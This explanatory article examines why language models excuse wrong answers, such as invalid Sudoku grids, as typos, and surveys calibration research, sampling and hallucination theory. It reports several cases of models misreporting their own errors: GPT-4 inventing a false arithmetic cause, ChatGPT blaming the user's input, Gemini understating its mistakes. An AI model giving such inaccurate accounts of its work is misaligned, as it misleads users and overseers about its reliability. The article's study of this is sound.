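# Why language models excuse wrong answers as typos, and what this shows about their calibration

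## What happens when a model calls a wrong answer a typo?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes give wrong answers without any sign of doubt. When a user objects, a model may apologise, blame a human kind of slip such as a typo, a miscount or a skipped step, and offer a new answer. The confident error bears on the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent of them are right. The excuse raises a separate puzzle, because a model has no keyboard and it is not obvious what would count as a typo.

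### A Sudoku with two wrong answers

A small Sudoku makes the exchange easy to check. On a 4×4 grid, each row, each column and each of the four 2×2 boxes must contain the digits 1 to 4 exactly once. Suppose a user types in this puzzle, with a dash for each empty cell:

```
1 2 | - 4
- - | 1 -
----+----
- 1 | - -
4 - | - 1
```

The puzzle can be solved without guessing. The top row is missing only a 3. The top-left box is then missing a 3 and a 4, and the first column already has a 4 at the bottom, so row two must begin 3, 4. A 2 completes that row. The first column is now missing only a 2 and the second column only a 3, which makes the bottom row 4321. The third column is still missing a 4, so row three ends 4, 3. The only solution is 1234, 3412, 2143, 4321.

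In a hypothetical exchange, a model presents a wrong grid as the finished solution. When the user says it is wrong, the model says it made a typo and gives another grid. How to interpret this exchange depends largely on which wrong grid the model gave.

| | Solution | One-swap grid | Four-column grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1234 | 1234 | 1234 |
| Row 2 | 3412 | 3412 | 3412 |
| Row 3 | 2143 | 2134 | 3142 |
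| Row 4 | 4321 | 4321 | 4231 |
| Columns with a repeated digit | none | third and fourth | all four |
| Empty cells with the right digit | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

In the one-swap grid, the last two digits of row three are swapped and everything else is right. A person copying out the solution in a hurry could easily make that mistake. The four-column grid is harder to excuse as a typo. Its rows and boxes are all valid, but every column contains a repeat. The errors can be described as two swaps, a 2 with a 3 in each of the lower rows, where the swap in row four repairs exactly the boxes that the swap in row three would have broken. Two independent typos would be unlikely to do that. Whatever process produced those digits applied the row and box rules but not the column rule.

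However, an error that looks like a typo, such as the one-swap grid, may still come from a broken method. Without the column rule, the puzzle has eight solutions instead of one, because row two can begin 3, 4 or 4, 3 and the lower half can take four forms. Both wrong grids are among the seven that break the column rule. A process that ignored columns and picked among the eight at random would therefore produce the one-swap grid as often as the four-column grid.

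Scoring can blur the difference further. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), which uses 4×4 puzzles with 12 of the 16 cells empty, counts a puzzle as solved only if the whole grid matches the solution, so both wrong grids would fail. *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026) instead counts the share of empty cells that a model fills correctly. The one-swap grid would earn 78 per cent, and the four-column grid would earn 56 per cent even though its method skipped a third of the rules.

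### Four claims in one exchange

A real case resembles the four-column grid. iLind's *AI meets Sudoku* (2026) describes an experiment that February in which the blogger gave Google's Gemini a photograph of an ordinary 9×9 puzzle. Within seconds, Gemini returned a completed grid and an explanation of its method. Every row and box was valid, but every column repeated at least one digit. When the blogger asked whether the solution might be incorrect, Gemini's reply contained an admission of "a few errors", a correct restatement of the rules and a new grid described as double-checked. Several columns of the new grid still repeated digits.

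Gemini did not use the word "typo", but the exchange has the same structure as the constructed one. A model can make four claims in such an exchange. Its answer is that a certain grid solves the puzzle, its admission is that the grid does not, its stated cause explains how the wrong digits got there, and its new answer is that some other grid is the solution. Each claim can be true or false regardless of the others. Gemini's answer was false. Its admission was true but understated, since repeats in all nine columns are more than a few errors. It gave no cause beyond the errors themselves, and its new answer was false.

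A model's admission of error can also be false, for instance when a user objects to a correct grid and the model apologises anyway. Even a true admission is not evidence for the cause the model gives, because the user has already said the grid is wrong and the model only has to agree.

In an undated transcript on the blog HelloACM, an early ChatGPT gave a plainly false cause for its error. The blogger entered a 9×9 puzzle with zeros for the empty cells, received a malformed grid and complained that it was not even a valid Sudoku. ChatGPT apologised for its mistake but attributed it to "multiple zeros" in the user's puzzle. It then produced two more wrong grids and presented the last as the result of a depth-first search, which tries digits systematically and backtracks from dead ends. That grid still contained zeros, which ChatGPT explained as cells with several valid solutions. The blogger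 had already solved the puzzle by hand, and a solver program had returned the same complete grid.

Anyone can check the model's first answer, its admission of error and its new answer against the rules in a minute or two. Calling the error a typo is a claim about what happened inside the model's computation, and judging that claim requires knowing how the computation works.

### How a model produces an answer

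A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, or a digit. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary being the next one. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model on an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. The model learns from this how all sorts of text tend to continue, including puzzle solutions and apologies.

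Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies and use reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as comparing a Sudoku grid with its solution.

To write a reply, the program chooses one token, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats. The choice usually involves chance. Suppose the model has written row three of the small puzzle as far as 2, 1, and now gives the digit 4 a probability of 90 per cent, the digit 3 8 per cent, and all other tokens 2 per cent together. If the program draws in proportion to these probabilities, it writes a 3 about once in twelve attempts. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is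 the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the digit 4 to about 99 per cent. At 0 the program always takes the most probable token. *Temporal Self-Distillation* runs its Sudoku tests at this setting.

Before answering, many current models write a chain of thought, often hidden from the user, in which they can try digits, find conflicts and start again. The chain of thought is made of tokens, like the rest of the output, and the model can copy from it when it writes the final grid. Without one, an ordinary model has to write the grid from left to right and cannot go back to change a digit. In a 2023 lecture reported by GeekWire, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said that GPT-4 had trouble with Sudoku because the puzzles require backtracking and GPT-4 was a "feed forward" tool.

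Lee's explanation fits a model that answers at once, but a model trained to predict tokens can still learn to solve Sudokus. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (Shah, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained only on next-token prediction that solved 94 per cent of its puzzles completely. The training text had to list a solver's steps in logical order, with each digit placed once the earlier ones had determined it. Without that order, the models failed to learn the task. A grid printed row by row is in the wrong order for solving. In the small puzzle, the 3 that opens row two depends on the 4 in the bottom row, so a model that starts printing straight away must make that inference before it reaches the 3.

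A chain of thought can also introduce new kinds of errors. *BeyondBench* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a 9×9 puzzle with 45 empty cells. The plain version filled 12 cells correctly and ended with eight rule violations. The "thinking" version, which writes a long chain of thought, reached 28 correct cells but then lost track of which cells to undo when it tried to backtrack. Wrong digits that result from this are bookkeeping mistakes made well before the model writes the final grid.

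### What would make "typo" true

A person makes a typo when they know the right word but hit the wrong key. The term could also apply to a model that had the right answer available but made an error in outputting it. This could happen in at least two ways. Random sampling could select an improbable digit when the model had favoured the right one, or the model could miscopy a correct grid from its chain of thought.

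Unlucky draws need not be rare. If a model gives the right digit a probability of 98 per cent at each of the nine empty cells, the chance that all nine come out right is 0.98 to the ninth power, or about 83 per cent. About one grid in six would therefore contain an error, even though the model favoured the right digit in every cell. With 45 empty cells, about six grids in ten would contain one.

A slip of this kind also differs from a typist's in what follows it. A typist who had the solution to hand would return to it after a wrong digit, whereas every token the model writes after a wrong digit depends on that digit. After an unlucky 3 in row three (2, 1, 3), only a 4 completes the row, so one bad draw is enough to produce the swapped pair. The four-column grid could also have begun with one bad draw, a 3 at the start of row three. But that 3 would be directly beneath another 3, and the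 model would still be choosing the later digits to fit the rows and boxes without regard to the columns. Bad luck could explain the first wrong digit in that grid, but hardly the other three.

A model's claim that a wrong answer was a typo is more plausible if the model often solves such puzzles. *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (2025) reports that open-source models solved fewer than 1 per cent of 2,293 puzzles of size 6×6, while OpenAI's latest model at the time solved 65 per cent. The open-source models' wrong grids are almost never typos, because those models almost never worked out the right grid, but the excuse is worth checking when it comes from the OpenAI model.

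One way to check is to give the model the same puzzle several dozen times. If the right grid was available to it, most attempts should produce that grid, and the errors should fall in different places. If its method ignores columns, digits will keep repeating in the columns. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because in the old one the model is continuing text that includes the wrong grid and the objection. For this reason, Gemini's second grid is suggestive but not a clean test. It also helps to run the model at temperature 0, because an error that persists there isn't due to random sampling. Where a developer discloses token probabilities, one can check whether the right digit was the most probable one for the cell. Even ninety correct grids in a hundred new attempts would show only that the model can usually produce the right grid, not that it could have done so on the attempt that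 went wrong.

The chain of thought, if one can read it, offers more direct evidence. If it contains 2143 and the final answer has 2134, the model has miscopied, which is about as close to a typo as a model can get. If the wrong row is already in the chain of thought, the model made the mistake earlier and copied it accurately into the answer. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a sample in which a correct grid never appears. The model, a type that fills in a passage over several passes rather than strictly from left to right, copied out the four rows of a 4×4 puzzle and then listed the same four rows as its columns. It concluded that one could verify that all rows, columns and boxes were correct, and gave a 20-digit answer for a 16-cell grid. However, the absence of a correct answer from the chain of thought doesn't prove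 that the model never worked it out, because a model can infer a digit without writing the inference down. Many users also see only a summary of the chain of thought, or none of it.

The last test is to compare the wrong grid with the solution and check whether a single slip explains the difference. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the typical failures on hard 9×9 puzzles as duplicated digits, broken boxes, misread givens and unfinished grids. A lone duplicate might be a slip, but an unfinished grid is not, and a misread given means that the model was solving a different puzzle. On its own, this is the weakest of the tests, because a broken method can produce a grid that is one swap away from the correct one, as the eight column-free solutions show.

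If a model's error passed all three tests, "typo" would be a fair figure of speech for it. But the model might not have had access to that fact when it used the word. It could be right by luck, just as a person who always blames traffic for being late is sometimes right.

### Excuses from 2022 and 2023

ChatGPT was explaining away its errors within weeks of its release in November 2022. In *To err is neural*, Vipul published logs of elementary arithmetic questions he had put to ChatGPT that December. It stated that 1 is not a positive integer, and a little later that it is. When Vipul pointed out the contradiction, ChatGPT apologised "for the confusion" and explained that the earlier statement had referred to the specific definition of prime and composite numbers. No definition of prime or composite numbers excludes 1 from the positive integers. The explanation presented a plain error as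 a matter of context, and when Vipul asked whether that was really its position, ChatGPT defended it.

Microsoft researchers had early access to GPT-4, first in a version code-named Davinci3. *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (Lee, Goldberg and Kohane, 2023) prints an exchange from the autumn of 2022 in which Lee asked Davinci3 to rewrite a poem with an internal rhyme in every line. When Lee pointed out that the last line had none, Davinci3 agreed, but replied that it had found no way to add one without changing the meaning too much, and that the line was too important and powerful to "mess with". The exchange offers no way to check whether these were the real reasons. Lee remarks that such errors can "actually feel intentional", though he thinks it goes too far to say that the system has a mind of its own.

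A second exchange in the book can be checked, because the excuse is a piece of arithmetic. Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard, gave GPT-4 a patient's salt intake and systolic blood pressure on ten consecutive days and asked how strongly the two were correlated. GPT-4 gave a Pearson correlation coefficient of 0.88. The formula, with x for salt, y for blood pressure and a bar for the average, is

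r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

and the correct value is 0.97. Kohane said that he had got 0.97 and asked why the estimate was so different. GPT-4 suggested that he might have entered the data wrongly, rounded differently or used another formula, such as Spearman's rank correlation. The printed data rule Spearman out. Both series rise every single day, so their rank orders agree perfectly and Spearman's coefficient is exactly 1.

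Kohane then pasted in the output of a statistics program. GPT-4 now thanked him, admitted an error and wrote that it had "accidentally" forgotten to square one of the terms in the sum of squared deviations. It added that it also got 0.97 with the correct formula.

The cause GPT-4 gave can be tested, and it is wrong. The sums of squared deviations are in the denominator of the correlation coefficient. Every deviation in the data is larger than 1 in size, except that of one blood-pressure reading, which is 0.003 from the average and makes no difference either way. Leaving a deviation larger than 1 unsquared makes the denominator smaller and the coefficient larger. The slip GPT-4 described would therefore have left the result at about 0.97 or raised it, in some cases above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. It could not have lowered the result to 0.88. GPT-4 was right to admit an error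 and its new answer was correct, but its explanation of the error was false. Kohane had already supplied the 0.97, and the reply shows no calculation. The book does not settle whether GPT-4 made the reason up.

Lee told the story again in a podcast that Microsoft Research (2023) published that March. He said that in problems of this kind GPT-4 "seems to consistently forget to square a term", and that when told of the mistake, it sometimes first replied that the user had made it. If Lee based this diagnosis on GPT-4's own account, he was repeating the model's excuse as an expert description of the fault. He added that GPT-4 accused the user less often as the system improved.

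His team's remedy was to have a second instance of GPT-4 check the first one's work, because it seemed "less attached" to answers it had not written. *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT 4*, an article Lee co-wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that same month, gives an example in which GPT-4, in a new session, read an earlier conversation and detected a falsehood it had written there. In a review of Lee's book, the patient advocate who writes as e-Patient Dave (2023) singled out Sudoku as the exception among GPT-4's errors, because the model could not find and fix its mistakes there even when a user pointed them out. If he is right, GPT-4's apologies for wrong grids at the time could have been based on little more than the user's complaint.

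## When does a confident error show poor calibration?

A perfectly calibrated model still makes confident errors. Of the answers it gives with 95 per cent confidence, one in twenty is wrong, and that one may be worded just like the other nineteen. If the model gives 10,000 such answers in a day, about 500 will be wrong. Users are probably more likely to post a wrong Sudoku solution than a right one, so screenshots of failures would accumulate for a calibrated model as well as for an overconfident one.

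A single wrong answer shows that a model's confidence was too high only if the model put it at 100 per cent, because that level allows for no errors. At any lower level, calibration has to be measured over many answers. A tester groups answers that the model gave with similar confidence and counts how many are right. This requires a figure for the model's confidence, and "here is the completed grid" doesn't contain one.

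### Three ways to read a model's confidence

One possible measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigned to the tokens in its answer. If the answer is a single token, such as "yes", the measure is that token's probability. For a longer answer, it is the product of the token probabilities, which is how nine digits at 98 per cent each came to 83 per cent for a whole grid.

A tester can also ask the model how sure it is. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) treats this stated confidence as the true test of whether a model can judge its own certainty, because with token probabilities an outside observer does the judging. The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times, in separate conversations, and measure the share of attempts that end in the same answer.

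When a model answers without a chain of thought, its token probability and agreement should match, because at temperature 1 it produces a given grid as often as the product of the grid's token probabilities implies. With a chain of thought, the two can differ. Suppose a model reaches the same wrong grid in four attempts out of ten and, when asked, states 95 per cent confidence in it. Each time, it copies the grid from its chain of thought into its answer, so the copied grid has a token probability of 99 per cent. The model's confidence in the wrong grid is then 99, 95 or 40 per cent, depending on whether it is measured by token probability, stated confidence or agreement.

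Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, planned to score token probabilities against the correct answers. However, once a model had written that the answer should be C, the probability of the C that followed was heavily biased, so they reported the comparison only with a warning about this bias.

Measures of confidence also gave conflicting results in Pawitan and Holmes's *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), which tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2. On two sets of reasoning questions, the models' first answers were right 62 to 70 per cent of the time. On the set that required judging whether an argument was logically valid, GPT-4 Turbo gave all its answers a confidence score of 100, and its median token probability was above 99.5 per cent. But when the researchers asked it to think again carefully,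 it changed 98 per cent of its wrong answers and 83 per cent of its right ones. Pawitan and Holmes point out that a user who asks for a second look only after wrong answers would think the model is very good at correcting itself.

How often a model keeps its answer isn't a stable measure of its confidence. On questions about cause and effect, Mistral kept 13 per cent of its answers when simply asked to think again, but 98 per cent when the researchers first asked how confident it was and then presented the request as routine double-checking. Agreement across repeated runs can overstate a model's accuracy, because a method that always fails in the same way gives the same wrong answer each time. At temperature 0, the models' answers differed between runs on only about 1 per cent of questions, although roughly a third of their answers were wrong.

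Researchers disagree about which measure of a model's confidence is best. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than token probability in most cases. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* favours token probabilities. On US medical exam questions, the models stated a confidence above 80 per cent whether they were right or wrong, while high token probabilities were significantly more common for right answers. The two results are compatible because the first concerns how closely confidence matches accuracy, and the second concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

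### Calibration error, Brier score and ranking

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states one of two confidence levels each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 20 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

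ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. The model in the table has an ECE of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Its overconfidence (average confidence minus overall accuracy) is also 14 points, 85 per cent minus 71 per cent, because the model is overconfident in both groups. If it had been underconfident in one group, the gaps would have partly cancelled out in the overconfidence figure but not in the ECE.

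Some of the error may be due to chance. Sixty answers at 95 per cent confidence should include about three errors. A calibrated model would make 15 or more errors in fewer than one in a million such sets, so the upper row is strong evidence of overconfidence. The lower row has two fewer right answers than the expected 28, which chance easily explains.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

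Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 95 per cent adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. At 70 per cent, the figures are 0.09 and 0.49. The total for the 100 answers is 45 × 0.0025 + 15 × 0.9025 + 26 × 0.09 + 14 × 0.49 = 22.85, which gives a Brier score of 0.2285. Lower is better, and a model that put every answer at 50 per cent would score 0.25. The 15 confident errors account for more than half of the total.

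Neither number isolates whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which matters a great deal to users. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this. It pairs every right answer with every wrong answer and gives the share of pairs in which the right one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The 71 right and 29 wrong answers in the example form 2,059 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 630 of them and the lower in 390, and the other 1,039 are ties, so the AUROC is only 0.56.

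A model can be well calibrated but rank its answers badly, or the reverse. If the model relabelled its 95s as 75s and its 70s as 65s, its ECE would drop to zero and its AUROC would stay at 0.56. A model that put every right answer at 95 per cent and every wrong one at 85 would rank them perfectly, but with the same 71 right answers its ECE would be 0.28. Its user could learn to distrust the 85s, whereas the user of the relabelled model would know how many wrong answers to expect but have little idea which they were.

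*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* shows how poorly a model's confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 8 or more to 165 of its 166 right answers, but also to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant but almost useless, because a reader who accepted only the high-confidence answers would find 71 per cent of them right, compared with 70 per cent of all answers.

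### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, and 79 per cent of their answers were right. That 9-point gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions.

The most Sudoku-like of the six question sets comes from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, where a typical question asks which schedule satisfies a list of rules. On the 86 questions left after data cleaning, GPT-4o was right 36 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 86 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 97 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 98 per cent. OpenAI's o3 was just as accurate as Gemini but underconfident, averaging only 82 per cent. A confident wrong answer from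 GPT-4o would therefore fit a pattern of overconfidence, while one from Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a rare error by a model whose average confidence was close to its accuracy.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval in which they could vary difficulty alone. They gave a model a person's sex and the age the person had already reached, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also had to state how likely its guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability for a guess k and a margin r:

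p = Σ Sᵢ · qᵢ, for all ages i from k − r to k + r

Sᵢ is the chance that someone who has reached the given age will live to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i will die at that age. Because the life table gives probabilities, even a single answer can show that a model's confidence is too high or too low. One Sudoku answer isn't enough to show this, because a grid is either right or wrong.

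With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the actual probability was 9.6 per cent. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 per cent. Like people, the models tended to be overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest ones, because their confidence changed less than the difficulty did. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed. The average correlation between stated confidence and actual probability was 0.94 in the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.48 in the other six.

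Some of the reasoning models may have relied partly on memorized data. About 71 per cent of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of using specific values from the life tables. The pattern of over- and underconfidence also appeared in the 4,188 responses without any such signs, but only 80 of those came from these two models. The newest models in the study date from mid-2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

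*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, also finds that models are insensitive to difficulty. The models could identify the hardest problems as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success rates. A red herring in the question did the most damage on problems the model had rated easy.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five standard benchmarks. The models often stated a confidence above 85 per cent even when they were wrong. Their overconfidence was hard to see on the two easiest benchmarks, where they got more than 90 per cent of the questions right. It was plain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong at least once, where every model scored below 40 per cent. If a model always says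 95 per cent, its calibration error is the gap between 95 per cent and its accuracy, so it will look well calibrated on any test that is easy enough.

### Confidence after the work is done

When a model calls its error a typo, it is judging an answer it has already given, so it matters whether models judge their answers more accurately after producing them. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on this. In one study, 164 people each tried to identify 20 quick sketches, as in the game Pictionary, and ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did the same task 30 times. Both the people and the chatbots estimated their scores before and after the task.

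| Average out of 20 | People | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before | 13.10 | 13.23 | 10.03 |
| Actual score | 12.38 | 12.50 | 0.93 |
| Estimate after | 12.87 | 16.07 | 14.40 |

People's estimates improved slightly with experience. ChatGPT made the better forecasts at first, but its estimates got worse, and Gemini raised its estimate after getting almost everything wrong. Gemini's confidence in individual guesses still tended to be higher for right guesses than for wrong ones (AUROC 0.74), though it had very few right answers. The pattern was reversed in an earlier study in the same paper, in which Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted Oscar winners. Its average estimate of 6.13 correct categories out of nine matched its average score exactly, but its AUROC of 0.58 was not clearly better than chance.

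Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon's own account of the research, reports that both the people and the models tended to be overconfident. The paper's results are more mixed. For instance, ChatGPT-3.5 was well calibrated when it predicted American football results, and the people in that study were slightly underconfident.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem. When Mei and colleagues had two of their models reason at greater length, calibration improved where accuracy did. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 per cent and the calibration error fell by 5.5 per cent. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely rose and the calibration error grew. On questions that a model got wrong at every length of reasoning, the calibration error rose between the shortest and longest settings, by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude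 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmarks probably differ because reasoning helps a model work out consequences but doesn't supply facts it lacks. Solving a sudoku only requires working out consequences, so longer reasoning should help, except on puzzles that remain too hard for the model.

Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a new session and asked it to find the flaws and state a new confidence. In one example, a model had wrongly dated an artwork to 1961 with 75 per cent confidence. After the review, its confidence fell to 20 per cent. The reviews improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which became more confident.

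Opposition doesn't necessarily lower a model's confidence either. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates between pairs of different models. After each of three speeches, both debaters privately estimated their chance of winning. The average estimate was 72.9 per cent after the opening speeches and 83.3 per cent at the end. Each debate can have only one winner, so the average should be 50 per cent, and the models were overconfident whoever won. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75 per cent or higher. When models debated copies of themselves and the researchers told them that their chance was exactly 50 per cent, the average still rose from 50 to 57.1 per cent.

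These debaters became more confident when challenged, whereas GPT-4 Turbo abandoned most of its answers when politely asked to think again. The tasks may explain the difference, because a debater has a side to defend, while GPT-4 Turbo's prompt can sound like a hint that the answer is wrong. Either way, if a model gives in as soon as a user objects to its Sudoku, that doesn't show that its confidence in the grid was low.

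### The typo claim is a second assertion

When a model calls its wrong grid a typo, it makes a new claim with its own level of confidence. This claim is about what happened when the model wrote the grid, not about the puzzle, and the model usually states it without a "probably" or a numerical probability.

Calling the error a "typo" also defends the first claim, because it implies that the model had solved the puzzle, was right to be confident in its solution, and only made a mistake in writing it down. But the user received the written grid, so the model's confidence in that grid should account for writing mistakes, and should be lower if they are frequent. If a model finds the right solution 99 per cent of the time and copies it correctly 90 per cent of the time, it should be about 89 per cent confident in what it prints.

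The explanation matters for the next answer too. Suppose a user believes there is a 90 per cent chance that a model has a sound method, which prints a wrong grid 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it ignores columns and picks at random among the eight grids that satisfy the row and box rules of the small puzzle, so it is wrong seven times out of eight. Before seeing any answer, the user should expect a right grid with a probability of about 87 per cent. After one wrong grid, the chance that the method is sound falls to

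(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.875) ≈ 0.34

and the chance that a fresh attempt will be right falls to about 41 per cent. One error proves nothing about the model's calibration in general, yet it should more than halve this user's trust in the next grid. If the user accepts the typo explanation, the method must be sound and the figure goes back up to 95 per cent. The excuse therefore raises the user's confidence in the new grid a great deal, without any evidence that the excuse is true.

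Standard calibration tests cannot measure how far to trust a model's claim that an error was a typo. They need a stated or measured confidence, an answer key, and enough similar claims to compare the two. Mei and colleagues limit their definition of calibration to questions with an explicit correct answer. A Sudoku has a correct answer, but there is no answer key for why a model printed a 3 instead of a 4. Even ordinary expressions of doubt can go unscored. Michael and colleagues excluded 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them.

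Some tests ask models about their own past work, but they don't score explanations of errors. In the Pictionary study, models were asked after the game how many guesses had been right, not why the others had been wrong. Michael and colleagues came closer. They showed each model a set of ready-made answers, told it that it had given them itself, and asked how likely each was to be correct. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96 per cent and o3's was 54 per cent, while 52 per cent of the answers were right. The answers came from an existing dataset, but the test scored only the models' judgements of correctness, so a model was not penalised for accepting the false claim that the answers were its own.

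To score a model's typo claims, a researcher would collect many wrong grids that the model had called typos, ask how sure it was of each explanation, and check the explanations by rerunning the puzzles and reading the chains of thought. If the model was 90 per cent confident in each of 100 explanations and the checks supported 20 of them, its calibration error on explanations would be 0.70, though its calibration error on the Sudokus themselves could still be zero.

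## Why do models give wrong answers without expressing doubt?

Pretraining would lead a model to produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim and argues that such errors survive later training because developers score models in ways that reward guessing.

### Errors that start in pretraining

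The proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that can write statements can also be used to judge them, by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the model judges badly by this method, it must also write falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Their judging test draws half its items from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half at random from E. The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The bound is

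error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes something in E. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The bound follows from two cases. If an error lies above the threshold, the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If a valid statement lies below the threshold, the model gives too little probability to something the training text contains. Low-probability valid statements can receive at most |V|/|E| of the missing probability, and the mismatch δ accounts for some more, but the rest goes to errors.

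Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling its probabilities up or down. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns a single threshold. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, can therefore avoid errors on hard-to-judge statements only by being badly calibrated in this sense.

The bound matters most for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Nothing else about a person reveals the date, so a model that has never seen it can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it altogether. This is an old statistical idea of Alan Turing's: the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. For N training examples of arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show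 that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of examples whose fact appears only once, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If N is a billion and s is 20 per cent, a base model with a δ of zero gets at least 19 per cent of birthdays wrong. With a million examples, the guarantee drops to about 8 per cent.

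As *Innovation* (2026) points out, an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, counted as fact any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. The 2025 version defines validity separately but still assumes that the training text is free of errors. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to lead to more wrong answers.

A base model can be well calibrated and still sound certain. Suppose it gives each of the 365 possible birthdays the same probability. The program picks one at random and prints "7 March", in the same words it would use if that date's probability were 99 per cent. Repeating the question reveals the uncertainty. The researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

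A Sudoku solution is not an arbitrary fact, because the rules determine it. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write that recurring regularities such as grammar don't lead to unavoidable errors, and the column rule recurs in every valid grid. Sudoku errors fit better with another cause in the 2025 paper, a model that is poorly suited to the task. For questions with one right answer among C choices, the bound becomes

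error rate ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · m

where m is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach. Take a type of model that cannot apply the column rule, and give it the 4×4 puzzle from the first section. Eight grids satisfy the other rules, and the model gives them all the same probability. Any threshold then labels all eight valid or all eight invalid, so m is one half and the error rate is at least 2 × 7/8 × 1/2, or seven in eight. That is exactly the error rate of picking among the eight at random.

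Such a model would benefit from a better method, not from more facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The related reasoning model R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought and correctly counted one.

### Why guessing pays

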